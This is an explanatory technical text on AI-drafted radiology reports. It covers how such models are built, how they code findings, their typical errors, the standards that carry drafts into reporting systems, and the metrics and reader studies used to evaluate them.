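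Newer models cover more than the chest. Harrison.Rad 1.5, for example, drafts reports on plain X-rays of most of the body and on mammograms. The developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of training. The language model first learned from radiology reports. The image encoder then learned to match about six million images with their reports and to reject wrong reports that were deliberately similar. Finally, the combined model trained on question-and-answer conversations about images.

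### Impressions from dictated findings

Software that writes only the impression has to choose what matters in the dictated findings, put it in order and phrase it the way the radiologist would.

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested AI-written impressions against radiologists' own on 200 CT reports from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Each report had three impressions: the radiologist's original, one from a Rad AI model trained on that radiologist's past reports, and one from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model given a detailed prompt without examples. The four original radiologists, three independent radiologists and three oncologists rated the impressions without knowing which was which.

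The original radiologists chose their own impressions over Rad AI's by a margin of 9 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.07). The independent radiologists had no preference between the two. Both groups clearly preferred either one to GPT-4.1's impressions, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for Rad AI's. The oncologists had no significant preference, and they rated GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer. The extra length that annoyed the radiologists may have helped the oncologists, who have to act on the report.

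The study provides stronger evidence that a customised model can match a radiologist's style than it does about accuracy. The independent radiologists agreed on correctness barely more than chance (0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the similar correctness scores are weak evidence. Rad AI's model also had an advantage in the comparison because it could learn from two to five years of each radiologist's reports.

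Rad AI, which sells this kind of software, funded the study and employed several of the authors, some of whom may own shares in the company. According to the paper, the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. However, Phadke, who wrote the first draft, and all the authors who ran the statistics list Rad AI as an affiliation.

A cheaper alternative to training a custom model is to add similar past cases to the prompt. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for CT scans of the lung arteries in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*. For each of 599 test reports, software searched a bank of 11,399 others for the three, five or ten most similar and gave them to a general-purpose model as examples. The model's impressions came closer to the originals in wording, but the scores did not measure whether the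 impressions were correct.

### Where the vocabulary comes in

In the findings-first route, the vocabulary can be the complete set of answers the detector can give. Each of a2z-Drafter's 182 findings needs a code only once, in the lookup table. A wrong entry in that table would affect every patient with the finding, but the software cannot produce a code that isn't in the table.

A vocabulary can also limit the wording. *IHRAS*, a research system for chest X-rays, gives a language model the detected diseases, their probabilities, the affected regions, and the patient's age and sex, and instructs it to comply with SNOMED CT. In principle this keeps the report to terms that have a code, but an instruction restricts the model less than a list of permitted terms would.

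An image-to-text model writes ordinary prose, so other software usually has to add the codes afterwards by finding the clinical terms in the text and linking each one to a concept. This works equally well on dictated reports and old ones. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model sorts archived reports into templates with German-language definitions. The model is open-weight, so a hospital can download it and run it on its own computers, and patient data need not leave the hospital.

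Software that codes the text must handle negations and hedges. Suppose the draft for the woman with the cough reads, "Right lower lobe opacity, possibly pneumonia, with no pleural effusion." The software marks the lobe, the opacity, pneumonia and pleural effusion as terms. It must then determine that "possibly" applies to pneumonia but not to the opacity, and that "no" applies only to the effusion. After finding a concept for each term, it stores the opacity as present, pneumonia as suspected and the effusion as known absent, using the SNOMED CT contexts described earlier.

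If the software omits each finding's status, the patient's record will list both pneumonia and an effusion. Some programs drop only the uncertainty. *RadRef* (2026), a method for scoring drafts, uses a prompt that classes "possible effusion" as present and "no effusion", "lungs are clear" and "resolved" as absent. That may work for scoring, but in her record it would turn suspected pneumonia into a diagnosis and remove the distinction between an effusion she never had and one that has cleared.

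Findings-first software can base a hedge on the detector's score, for instance by writing "possible" for scores between 0.4 and 0.7. An image-to-text model uses no such score and writes "possibly" because radiologists tend to use the word for similar images.

A separate program can check a report's wording against an image classifier's score. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes one called RAD-LINTER, in which a small language model trained on 1,816 examples judges whether the text on a finding agrees with the classifier. In a controlled test, it judged 98.5% of the text-score pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules given the same evidence. The developers have not yet tested it on images paired with the reports written for them or asked radiologists whether its warnings are useful.

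### How accurately language models assign codes

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code hospital discharge summaries in SNOMED CT. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced from memory did not exist in the current US edition. Counting each distinct code only once gives a higher range, 20% to 55%, because most invented codes appear only a few times, while correct ones, such as the code for a common disease, recur.

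Invented codes are the easiest errors to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit that software can calculate from the others, and nearly all the malformed codes had the wrong one. Looking up each code in the current release would catch the rest, as well as retired codes, which made up roughly 4% to 5% of the distinct codes.

Real codes with the wrong meaning are a bigger problem, because they pass both tests. When the researchers marked the exact phrases to code, the models chose the right concept only 30% to 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes when instructed to use SNOMED CT. For one blood test, it gave the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumour.

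Retrieval almost eliminated the invented codes. Software searched SNOMED CT for the five concept names closest to each phrase, and the model had to choose among them. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. But all three found only about a quarter of the terms they should have coded. KIRI, an older, dictionary-based type of system, cannot invent codes and found 78% of the terms, though it had the advantage of training on summaries from the same collection.

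These figures may not apply to radiology. Many of the phrases that led to invented codes were abbreviations for blood tests, which rarely appear in imaging reports. Still, one of the two invented codes that survived retrieval was for "leptomeningeal enhancement", a finding on brain scans. The authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a coding system that supplied part of the answer key, so a model could lose marks for choosing a different but defensible code. Even allowing for this, the results are too poor for a radiologist to leave a language model's codes unchecked.

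### Characteristic errors and their causes

Both AI drafts and radiologists' own reports can omit a finding or assert one that is not there. In a large chest X-ray study that Huang and colleagues cite, readers identified a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the rates were 11.3% and 9.7%. These rates are close, but some kinds of error are typical of software, and their causes differ.

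**Invented comparisons.** A draft may call a pneumothorax "new from prior exam" when the patient has never had an X-ray before. Kang and colleagues trace this to training reports by radiologists who could see earlier studies that the model did not receive. The formula makes the mechanism clearer. If developers leave S out, the model learns an average over all the histories that patients with similar images might have:

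`P(y | I, H) = Σ P(S | I, H) × P(y | I, S, H)`, summed over every possible S

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of image have an earlier study, and radiologists mention a change in half of those patients' reports. The model then gives comparison wording a 35% probability for every patient with that kind of image, including those on their first visit.

Kang and colleagues trained one version of MedGemma-4B with earlier studies and other context and another version without, then tested both with no context. Comparison words appeared in 22.9% of findings sections from the version trained without context and 10.7% from the version trained with it. For impressions, the shares were 43.8% and 25.8%. A model that has seen earlier studies in some training cases and an empty slot in others can learn when a comparison makes sense. The researchers counted 33 keywords, including "increased"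 and "stable", which can also describe a single image, so the true rates of comparison are probably lower. The difference is large, but the version trained with context still makes some comparisons when it has no earlier study. As a safeguard, a department could flag any comparison when the PACS holds no earlier study.

On a frontal chest X-ray, the patient's right lung appears on the left of the picture, so a model has to learn this reversal as well as where a finding is. Phadke and colleagues list identifying the correct side among the known weaknesses of general-purpose models in radiology. Training does little to correct this, because "left" and "right" fit the same sentences and a wrong side counts as only one wrong token.

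Findings-first software can calculate which side a finding is on from its position in the image, provided the image is oriented correctly. This helps only if the writing stage uses the calculated side. In *STRIVE*, the structured list determines which findings are present, but the model takes the side and the measurements from an earlier draft, so a sentence can match the list and still name the wrong lung.

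Nine radiologists compared MAIRA-X's reports with the originals for 600 studies, without knowing which was which. At least one finding was missing from 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the originals. Critical errors, meaning those that could affect the patient's safety or care, appeared in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the originals. These judgments are uncertain, because three radiologists reviewed each report and more than 80% of the corrections came from only one of the three.

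Rare findings are the hardest for a model to learn. Only 8.4% of the tubes and catheters in the Mayo data were in the wrong place. Sharma and colleagues doubled the number of these cases in training, which helped, but MAIRA-X still performed poorly on them. This weakness is serious because doctors often order an X-ray to check that a tube is in the right place. The training reports were also flawed, since about 15% of the originals in the study contained at least one error. A model that learns to imitate radiologists' reports will also learn their omissions.

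Findings-first software can leave a finding out of the draft because the finding isn't on the detector's list, its score falls just below the threshold, or the language model drops it from the text.

A draft can call a structure normal when no model assessed it, because the statement came from a template. Suppose a radiologist's chest template contains "No rib fracture", and the practice's detectors cover the lungs and heart but not the ribs. With no rib findings to replace it, the sentence stays in the draft and implies that someone or something checked the ribs.

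Training data can also lead a model to report anatomy outside the scan as normal. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) includes a prompt for rearranging chest CT reports under fixed headings. For the upper abdomen, the instruction reads: "If unremarkable or not imaged: No upper-abdominal abnormalities detected." A normal liver and a liver outside the scan therefore get the same sentence, and a model trained on such text cannot learn the difference.

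About 300,000 of the MAIRA-X training reports had findings sections of four words or fewer, most of which meant that the study was normal. On radiologists' advice, the MAIRA-X team replaced these sections with a standard text stating that the lungs were clear, the heart outline was normal, and there was no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. The radiologists who wrote the original reports had probably checked all of this but had not written it down.

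The remedy is to record "not assessed" separately from "absent" and, when a finding was not assessed, to omit the sentence or leave the field empty. The draft then looks less finished, but the radiologist can see where to look.

### Coverage, traceability and ease of checking

| | Findings-first | Image-to-text | Impression from dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | a2z-Drafter | MAIRA-X, Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Rad AI's custom model |
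| Coverage | A fixed list, such as 182 findings | Whatever the training reports described often enough | Whatever the radiologist dictated |
| Traceability | A sentence can link to a finding, a score and sometimes a place on the image | No direct link from a sentence to the image | A statement should match a dictated sentence |
| Checking | Look at each listed finding, then search for unlisted ones | Check every sentence against the images, then search for omissions | Compare the impression with the findings |

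Image-to-text models can potentially cover more findings, because they can describe anything that appears often enough in their training reports, but no one can list everything they are able to find. A department using a2z-Drafter can read the list of 182 findings and tell its radiologists what the software will never report, whereas MAIRA-X's weakness with misplaced tubes was discovered only through a detailed evaluation.

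Findings-first drafts are also easier to trace, as long as the software keeps each sentence linked to its detection. When a draft mentions a nodule, the radiologist can click through to the spot and dismiss the finding if it is a blood vessel. Harrison.Rad 1.5's developers have examined heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. A heatmap can show that the model relied on the wrong lung, but a bright patch in the right place does not prove that the sentence about it is correct.

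A drafted impression is the quickest kind of draft to check because the radiologist has just dictated the findings. The software works only from those findings, so it can't identify one the radiologist missed.

The routes are already beginning to overlap. HOPPR Presto accepts findings from vision-language models, and a program like RAD-LINTER could check a vision-language model's prose against separate detectors. This would add an independent check to the model's broad coverage, but only for findings the detectors cover. If the model leaves out a rare abnormality that no detector covers, the radiologist would still have to find it in the images.

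## Sending the draft and its codes to the reporting system

Drafting software usually runs on a separate AI platform, so its output has to reach the PACS, the RIS and the reporting software. Once the radiologist signs, the report and its codes go on to the health record. These systems use different formats, and each conversion can lose information.

### What each format carries

DICOM has formats for results as well as for images. A DICOM Structured Report (SR) holds findings and measurements as coded entries and can link each one to the image it came from. A DICOM Segmentation (SEG) marks the pixels that make up a region, such as a nodule. The PACS stores both with the scan, and a suitable viewer can show or hide the region on the image.

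RIS software mostly exchanges short text messages in version 2 of HL7, a family of standards for health data. Each line of a message is a segment, and vertical bars divide it into numbered fields. ORC-5, the fifth field of the order segment, holds the order's status, and OBX-5 holds the value of an observation.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's newer standard, which lets applications request parts of a patient's record over the web. In FHIR, an Observation holds one finding or measurement, and a DiagnosticReport links the Observations to the report's text, status and author.

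*AI Results (AIR)* (2022) covers the imaging side. It comes from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that publishes instructions for using such standards together. AIR requires software to express its results as a few basic types, including findings, measurements, locations and regions. A viewer that can display those types can then show a new vendor's results without special programming. For scans with many results, AIR offers an optional "result tree". In IHE's example, eight lung nodules and a suspected pneumonia produce 43 items. With a tree, the radiologist first sees only the overall Lung-RADS category and "pneumonia present", and opens the rest as needed.

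AIR does not require a particular vocabulary for most findings, so each hospital has to agree on one. Where a RadElement code has a SNOMED CT equivalent, the SNOMED CT code is the preferred code in DICOM, according to IHE. The SNOMED CT codes in DICOM's own code lists are free to use worldwide in DICOM objects, which eases the licensing problem described earlier.

IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page still lists the AIR profile, last revised in August 2025, as a trial version. An IHE committee worksheet records that 13 vendors tested the profile between 2022 and 2025, but that no one had yet tested result trees.

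AIR also does not cover worklists, the transfer of results to the health record or the wording of the report. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists AIR as one of seven IHE profiles for a reporting workflow with AI.

### The 7 mm nodule in one exchange

The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for radiologists in the United Kingdom, set out the messages between these systems in a 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. The woman's chest CT would pass through them roughly like this:

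1. The technologist marks the examination as complete in the RIS. This triggers the AI analysis, and the platform fetches the images from the PACS.
2. The platform finds the nodule and sends an SR and a SEG to the PACS.
3. The platform tells the RIS that the analysis is complete and names the abnormality.
4. The RIS moves the study to the reporting worklist, where radiologists can sort or filter by abnormality.
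5. The reporting software reads the SR and fills in the template: "7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe."

The SR from step 2, adapted from IHE's example of a lung nodule and much simplified, might contain:

```
Finding:         27925004 (SNOMED CT)  Nodule
Finding site:    45653009 (SNOMED CT)  Upper lobe of lung
  Laterality:    24028007 (SNOMED CT)  Right
Lesion density:  RID5741 (RadLex)      Solid
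Diameter:        7 mm, derivation: mean
Tracking ID:     Nodule 1
Algorithm:       Example Nodule Detector, version 2.1
```

The code for "solid" comes from RadLex, and most of the other codes come from SNOMED CT. "Derivation: mean" shows that 7 mm is the mean diameter, not the largest. If software reuses the tracking ID at the next scan, the ID links the two measurements.

The message in step 3 needs only two lines here, with invented order numbers:

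```
ORC|SC|ORD-1001|RAD-1001||A
OBX|1|ST|AI-FINDING||Lung nodule|||
```

The "A" in ORC-5 is the completion notice, and "Lung nodule" is in OBX-5. The last field, OBX-8, is for alerts about urgent findings such as a brain haemorrhage. It is empty because a 7 mm nodule is not an emergency.

In the completion notice, the Royal College uses the code "A" to mean that the AI has finished, but HL7 defines it as "some but not all results available". If another system sends "A" in HL7's sense, the RIS could release the study too early. A department should check which systems send this code before relying on it.

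The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI results to be in the PACS before the radiologist starts reading. If the platform fails and never sends the notice, the study could stay off the worklist, so the RIS needs to release it after a time limit. The radiologist would then need to know that the analysis failed. Under AIR, a search that finds no pneumothorax produces a coded negative result, but a failed analysis may produce no result. IHE leaves the failure to the workflow software, so a viewer that shows only results could make a failed analysis look much the same as a negative one.

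The consultation draft also requires every analysis to include a declaration listing the abnormalities the software looked for, with its sensitivity and specificity for each. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the abnormality whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. The list would help with the rib-fracture problem described earlier. If rib fractures are not on it, the radiologist can tell that "No rib fracture" came from the template. The Royal College prefers this information as coded entries in an SR. It accepts a PDF for now, but reporting software cannot easily use a PDF to remove the unsupported sentence.

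These details may change. On 26 August 2026, the Royal College's website still listed the previous edition, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), which was due for review in 2025.

Step 5 is the least standardised. IHE mentions reporting software that fills in a draft from an SR, but decided not to include ready-made report text in AIR. In its draft, the Royal College warns that radiologists must verify reports written by language models, but its specification has no field for the text of such a report. An image-to-text draft may have no coded findings to put in an SR, so it may depend on a connection that the vendor built for one reporting product.

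### From draft to final and amended

IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report* (2025), an early working version of a FHIR profile, assigns a status to each stage of a report. The last column below follows from the definitions given earlier, because a status code alone does not restrict who can read the text.

| Stage | FHIR status | Who should see the text |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft waiting, or radiologist editing | Registered | Radiology staff |
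| Early report released to clinicians | Preliminary | Clinicians, with a clear label |
| Radiologist has signed | Final | Clinicians and the patient |
| Radiologist has added to the signed report | Amended | The same readers, who need to know what changed |

The status "registered" is the closest fit for an AI draft, though HL7 defines it as a report that exists with nothing yet available. HL7 reserves "preliminary" for verified early results, so a draft that no radiologist has checked does not qualify. "Partial" is riskier because its definition allows unverified data, and a developer could reasonably think it suits an AI draft. HL7 also classes "preliminary" as a kind of "partial", so an application that shows partial reports to clinicians could also show them the draft.

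For changes made after the radiologist signs a report, HL7 distinguishes "corrected", for fixing an error, from the broader "amended". IHE's working version uses only "amended" for additions and leaves "corrected" for later work. A doctor who sees "amended" on the woman's report therefore has to read it to find out whether the radiologist added a detail or changed the diagnosis.

A draft can reach a clinician or patient early if the reporting software sends it to the health record with the wrong status, or if the receiving application ignores a correct status. According to Oracle's documentation for its health record software, a request for reports can return several statuses, and developers should filter them if they want only final or corrected reports. A patient portal without that filter could display any draft that had reached the record. The safest arrangement is to keep the draft in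 the reporting software until the radiologist signs or deliberately releases it.

Some receiving systems add their own safeguard. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) describes how hospitals send data to the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring AI. Since August 2024, the specification has required them to send only reports marked "final".

Unreviewed findings can also reach other doctors through the PACS, even if the draft text never leaves the reporting software. The SR arrives there as soon as the analysis finishes, and in many hospitals doctors outside radiology can open scans from the same archive. An emergency doctor could open the woman's CT and see "nodule, 7 mm" before any radiologist has looked at it. AIR requires viewers to tell users that results are available, but it lets hospitals decide whether a radiologist must approve them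 first. A hospital that wants approval first has to hold back the draft text and hide unapproved SR and SEG objects from other users.

### Codes that become text, and marks that become pixels

In the exchange above, the SR has separate codes for the nodule and for its site, side and density, but the RIS receives only the words "Lung nodule". Those words are enough to sort a worklist, but a filter for them will miss a second vendor's "Pulmonary nodule". AIR does not cover converting an SR into FHIR Observations, so the hospital or its vendors have to write that conversion. If they copy only the sentence into the DiagnosticReport, the health record gets a readable report without the codes.

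Codes can also arrive intact and still not match. IHE shows four ways to record the length of an adrenal nodule, from separate codes for the gland, the nodule and the length to a single code for "adrenal gland nodule length". A program written for one pattern may not recognise the others. The woman's SR has this problem too because it combines "nodule" with a site in the lung, whereas the Liverpool hospital's list uses the single code 786838002.

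For negative findings, IHE advises against recording "pneumonia" as the finding and adding "absent" as a modifier, because a program that ignores the modifier will read the finding as present. It prefers to put the negation in the label, as in "clinical finding absent: pneumonia". However, the 2022 text is inconsistent, using the SNOMED CT code for "clinical finding absent" in one place and the code for "clinical finding not suspected" in another, so a receiving program needs to recognise both.

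Some platforms send a secondary capture, which is a copy of the image with the AI's marks drawn into the pixels. Radiologists cannot switch the marks off, and other software cannot easily extract the nodule's size or side. The Royal College still accepts secondary captures but prefers SR and SEG, partly because trainees should be able to read the images before seeing the AI's marks. IHE left secondary captures out of AIR, although it recorded the argument that they work on basic viewers and cost little to connect. A practice with an older PACS may have no better option for display, but it should also ask the vendor for an SR so that the findings remain available as data.

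### Edits that leave the codes behind

Suppose the radiologist decides that the "nodule" on the woman's CT is a blood vessel seen end-on. She deletes the sentence and signs the report. The text is now correct, but the SR in the PACS still contains a nodule, and the RIS still lists one. If the software sends the original finding to the health record as an Observation, a search for patients who need a follow-up scan will return this patient, but her doctor will find no mention of a nodule in the report.

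A mismatch in a measurement is harder to notice. Suppose the radiologist corrects 7 mm to 9 mm in the text, but the coded value stays at 7 mm. If the nodule still measures 9 mm a year later, a program comparing the stored values will report 2 mm of growth that never happened.

A FHIR DiagnosticReport stores coded findings, the text of the impression and a formatted copy, such as a PDF, in separate places. FHIR requires the readable text to be safe for a person to use without the codes, but its automatic checks do not compare the meaning of the text with the codes. IHE's working version requires a digital fingerprint of the formatted copy, which can reveal whether the file was damaged or altered, but not whether it contradicts the codes.

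There are two main ways to keep the text and its codes together. The reporting software can link each sentence to its coded finding, so that editing or deleting one also changes the other. This works best for findings-first drafts, where the link exists from the start. Alternatively, software can code the signed text again, which also covers findings the radiologist dictated. This is less reliable because of the coding errors described earlier, so important codes would need a check before they reach the health record.

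The original AI result in the PACS needs correcting too. IHE suggests storing a new SR that names the radiologist as the observer and refers back to the AI's version. This preserves the software's original findings, but a program that retrieves only the older SR will still get the uncorrected result. The AIR committee called recording a radiologist's agreement or disagreement "really important" but left it out of the profile. Kämmerer (2025) reports that a 2024 test event in Trieste, with nine organisations and eight systems, showed the need for a standard way to share such assessments. IHE (2025) then published one, AI Result Assessment for Imaging, for trial use.

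Addenda can cause the same mismatch after signing. If a radiologist adds a missed nodule the next day, the software should send the new code along with the amended text. Otherwise the nodule will be missing from the record's coded findings even though the report mentions it.

### Missing model versions

Suppose a vendor updates its nodule detector in March, and in June a radiologist notices that it has been missing nodules near the heart. To find the affected patients, the department needs to know which version analysed each scan. The update date is only a rough guide if the vendor installed the new version on different servers on different days.

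AIR requires each result to give the manufacturer, product and software version of every algorithm that contributed to it, along with an identifier that works like a serial number and should change with every update. Viewers must be able to show these details. Records can still be inconsistent. In IHE's own example, a pneumonia detector is listed as version 3.1.202008 in the finding and 3.1.202006 in the accompanying heatmap, which is probably a typing error.

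The software version can also be lost when the result leaves the PACS. The two-line message to the RIS omits it, and a report that names only the radiologist does not show which software wrote the first draft. Findings-first drafts may need two software versions recorded, one for the detector and one for the language model that wrote the sentences. AIR covers only the analysis of images, so a hospital could follow it fully and still have no record of the language model. The reporting software should therefore store both versions and the prompt or template with the original draft. Without the original draft, the department cannot tell whether an error in the signed report came from the software or from the radiologist's edits.

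## Testing a drafting system before clinical use

Before radiologists start signing reports that began as AI drafts, a department needs to know how often those drafts are wrong. Published studies often don't report this. Of the 101 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, only 36 reported a clinically relevant outcome such as errors, expert ratings or reporting time. Researchers more often report automatic scores, which compare a draft with a reference report, usually the one a radiologist wrote for the same images. These scores are useful for comparing versions of a model because a program can score thousands of drafts overnight, but a draft with a high score can still contain a dangerous mistake.

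### Why word overlap is a poor test

The oldest scores, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summarisation. They count the words and short runs of words that two texts share. Suppose a radiologist wrote the first of these sentences and the software wrote the second:

- There is no pneumothorax on the right side.
- There is pneumothorax on the right side.

All seven words of the draft appear in the reference, so its precision, the share of its words that match, is 1.00. Its recall, the share of the reference's words that the draft reproduces, is 7/8, or 0.88. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.93. A draft that reads "The right lung remains fully expanded" means much the same as the radiologist's sentence but shares only "the" and "right" with it, so its F1 is 0.29. The false sentence therefore scores far higher on word overlap than the true one.

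### Comparing labels and findings

Label agreement detects a missing "no". A program called CheXbert marks which of 14 categories, such as pneumothorax or pleural effusion, the draft and the reference report each describe as present, and the score measures how well the two sets of labels match. Free air under the diaphragm, a sign of a perforated bowel, is not among the 14, so a draft can miss it without lowering its score. The labels also don't record the side or size of a finding.

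How a test treats uncertain findings also matters. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) counts uncertain labels as not positive, which would group "possible pneumonia" with no pneumonia. It also gives a perfect score to 12 pairs of reports in which CheXbert labeled nothing positive in either report.

RadGraph F1 covers more of the text. The RadGraph program picks out anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them. Suppose the reference reads "small left pleural effusion" and the draft reads "small right pleural effusion with atelectasis", atelectasis being a partial collapse of the lung. The reference has four items and the draft has five. Three match (small, pleural and effusion):

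```
precision = 3/5 = 0.60
recall    = 3/4 = 0.75
F1        = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67
```

The software scores the relations in the same way and averages the two results, according to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025). Here each text has three relations and two of them match, so the relation score is also 0.67, and so is the average.

That draft puts the fluid on the wrong side and includes a made-up finding, yet 0.67 would be an excellent score for a whole report. Chest X-ray systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*. The same paper notes that RadGraph also makes mistakes when it picks out terms, so a faithful draft in different words can score well below 1. There is no validated threshold that a department could use as a pass mark.

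Researchers have addressed some of these gaps. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses a version of RadGraph F1 restricted to terms and relations that concern left and right, which would expose the error above much more clearly. Change over time is harder to measure. The 2025 review found that the usual measures generally overlook it, so a draft that calls a growing effusion "stable" may score only slightly lower. Scores from different studies may also not be comparable. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) cautions against comparing the RadGraph F1 of a model that writes only the findings with that of a model that also writes other sections.

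### Composite scores and error counting

RadCliQ combines several measures in a weighted sum, with weights chosen to match the number of errors that radiologists counted:

`RadCliQ = w₀ + w₁ × (measure 1) + w₂ × (measure 2) + …`

Papers differ on which metrics make up RadCliQ. *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023) lists BLEU and RadGraph F1, while Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, add ROUGE and CheXbert. They accept that RadCliQ tracks radiologists' error counts well, but object that a single number is hard to interpret. A poor score could reflect a missed cancer or a series of trivial differences. Some of the evidence that RadCliQ agrees with radiologists comes from small samples. *FineRadScore* (2024), a method that corrects a draft line by line and grades each correction by severity, matched RadCliQ on a held-out test set of only 40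 pairs of reports.

Ostmeier and colleagues' own measure, GREEN, uses a language model to read the reference and the draft and list the errors. It has six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, comparisons that are not in the reference, and omitted comparisons. The model also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is:

`GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)`

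A draft with nine matched findings and one significant error scores 0.90, whether it missed a pneumothorax or overstated the size of an effusion. Insignificant errors don't affect the score, however many there are.

To test GREEN, the team used 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. GREEN reached 0.63 and RadGraph F1 reached 0.47. If there were no ties, GREEN would have put any two of these report pairs in the same order as the radiologists about 82% of the time, and RadGraph F1 about 74%. The radiologists agreed with one another only at 0.48 to 0.64 (0.41 to 0.60 in another passage of the paper), so GREEN is close to the best anyone could expect on this test. GREEN's plain error count did better than its score, with a correlation of 0.79 with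 the radiologists' counts.

GREEN's prompt, reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026), contains contradictory instructions. One is to identify false and missing findings, which appear in only one of the two reports, but a later one is to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports."

Newer work focuses on whether a measure can distinguish serious errors from harmless ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tests language-model judges on ReEvalMed, a benchmark with 200 samples for detecting clinically significant errors and 200 for tolerating harmless variations. A useful measure has to do well on both. *RadMatch* (2026) and *RadSEM* (2026) compare reports one finding at a time, which makes it easier to see what lowered a score.

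The RadMatch team planted errors in reports, intending every one to be clinically significant, and had four radiologists look for them. The radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be clinically significant. They considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A hypothetical scorer given the exact number of errors in each report would have agreed with the radiologists at a tau of only 0.70, about as well as they agreed with one another.

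All these measures treat the reference report as correct. If a radiologist overlooked the pneumonia in the woman with the cough and the draft names it, the score will count the pneumonia as a false finding. The flawed original reports in the MAIRA-X study show that this is a real concern.

### Rating AI and human reports against the images

A better test has radiologists look at the images and rate both the AI report and the human one, ideally without knowing which is which. Rating the human reports gives a baseline, because radiologists often want to change each other's work. In *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists accepted 51.3% of the AI reports without revision, close to the 54.0% they accepted of the human reports.

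*Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports the large chest X-ray study mentioned earlier for its error rates. Four radiologists each rated reports for 2,145 radiographs, for a total of 8,580 ratings per type of report. They would have signed 70.5% of the domain-specific model's reports as their own without changes, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those from GPT-4V, a general-purpose model.

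Some of the published counts do not match their percentages. The study's abstract gives the AI result as 6,047 of 8,680, but 2,145 times four is 8,580, and only that total produces 70.5%. Huang and colleagues' review has a larger error. Its text gives the AI reports' false-positive rate as 11.3%, or 1,527 of 8,580, but that fraction is 17.8%. The next clause gives the same count for the radiologists' missed findings, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The review's summary table has 971 of 8,580. Only this count matches the 11.3% rate, though the original study's abstract gives no false-positive count to confirm it.

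Each radiograph accounts for four of the 8,580 ratings, so the ratings are also not independent. If the correlation between ratings of the same image were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 8,580 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 3,432, independent ratings.

The result also depends on what raters are asked. The four radiologists ranked the AI report first of the three in 60.0% of ratings, even though they were slightly less willing to sign it unchanged. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a similar difference in a later study with seven raters. They accepted 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports when minor revisions were allowed, but only 66.8% and 75.7% with no revisions. The comparison without revisions matters more for a department that hopes to save editing time.

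*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with radiologists on 478 emergency patients. Three thoracic radiologists rated the reports in random order without knowing their source. One model, AIRead, had an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings, compared with 13.9% for the radiologists. The rates for the other four models ranged from 16.8% to 43.0%.

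Three things make AIRead's lead less convincing. Its maker, Soombit.ai, is among the authors' affiliations. A doctors' strike had increased the workload of the radiologists who wrote some of the original reports. The blinding was also imperfect, because raters could use length to tell the radiologists' reports, with a median of 5 words, from those of one model, MedGemma, with a median of 275.

Soombit.ai also made the model in the seven-rater study. According to AuntMinnie, that model was trained on 8.8 million reports from 42 institutions. Hong and colleagues give nearly identical figures for their model. The most favourable results may therefore all come from one family of models, and they may not apply to other products.

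Lim and colleagues also show why fluency is a poor measure of accuracy. Lingshu, another of the five models, missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, yet raters judged its language clear 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists.

### A local acceptance test

No published study uses a given hospital's patients, scanners and report templates, so the department has to run its own test. In local acceptance testing, a department checks a system on its own cases, against limits set in advance, before relying on it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends this testing. The plan below is for chest radiographs, and its numbers are illustrative.

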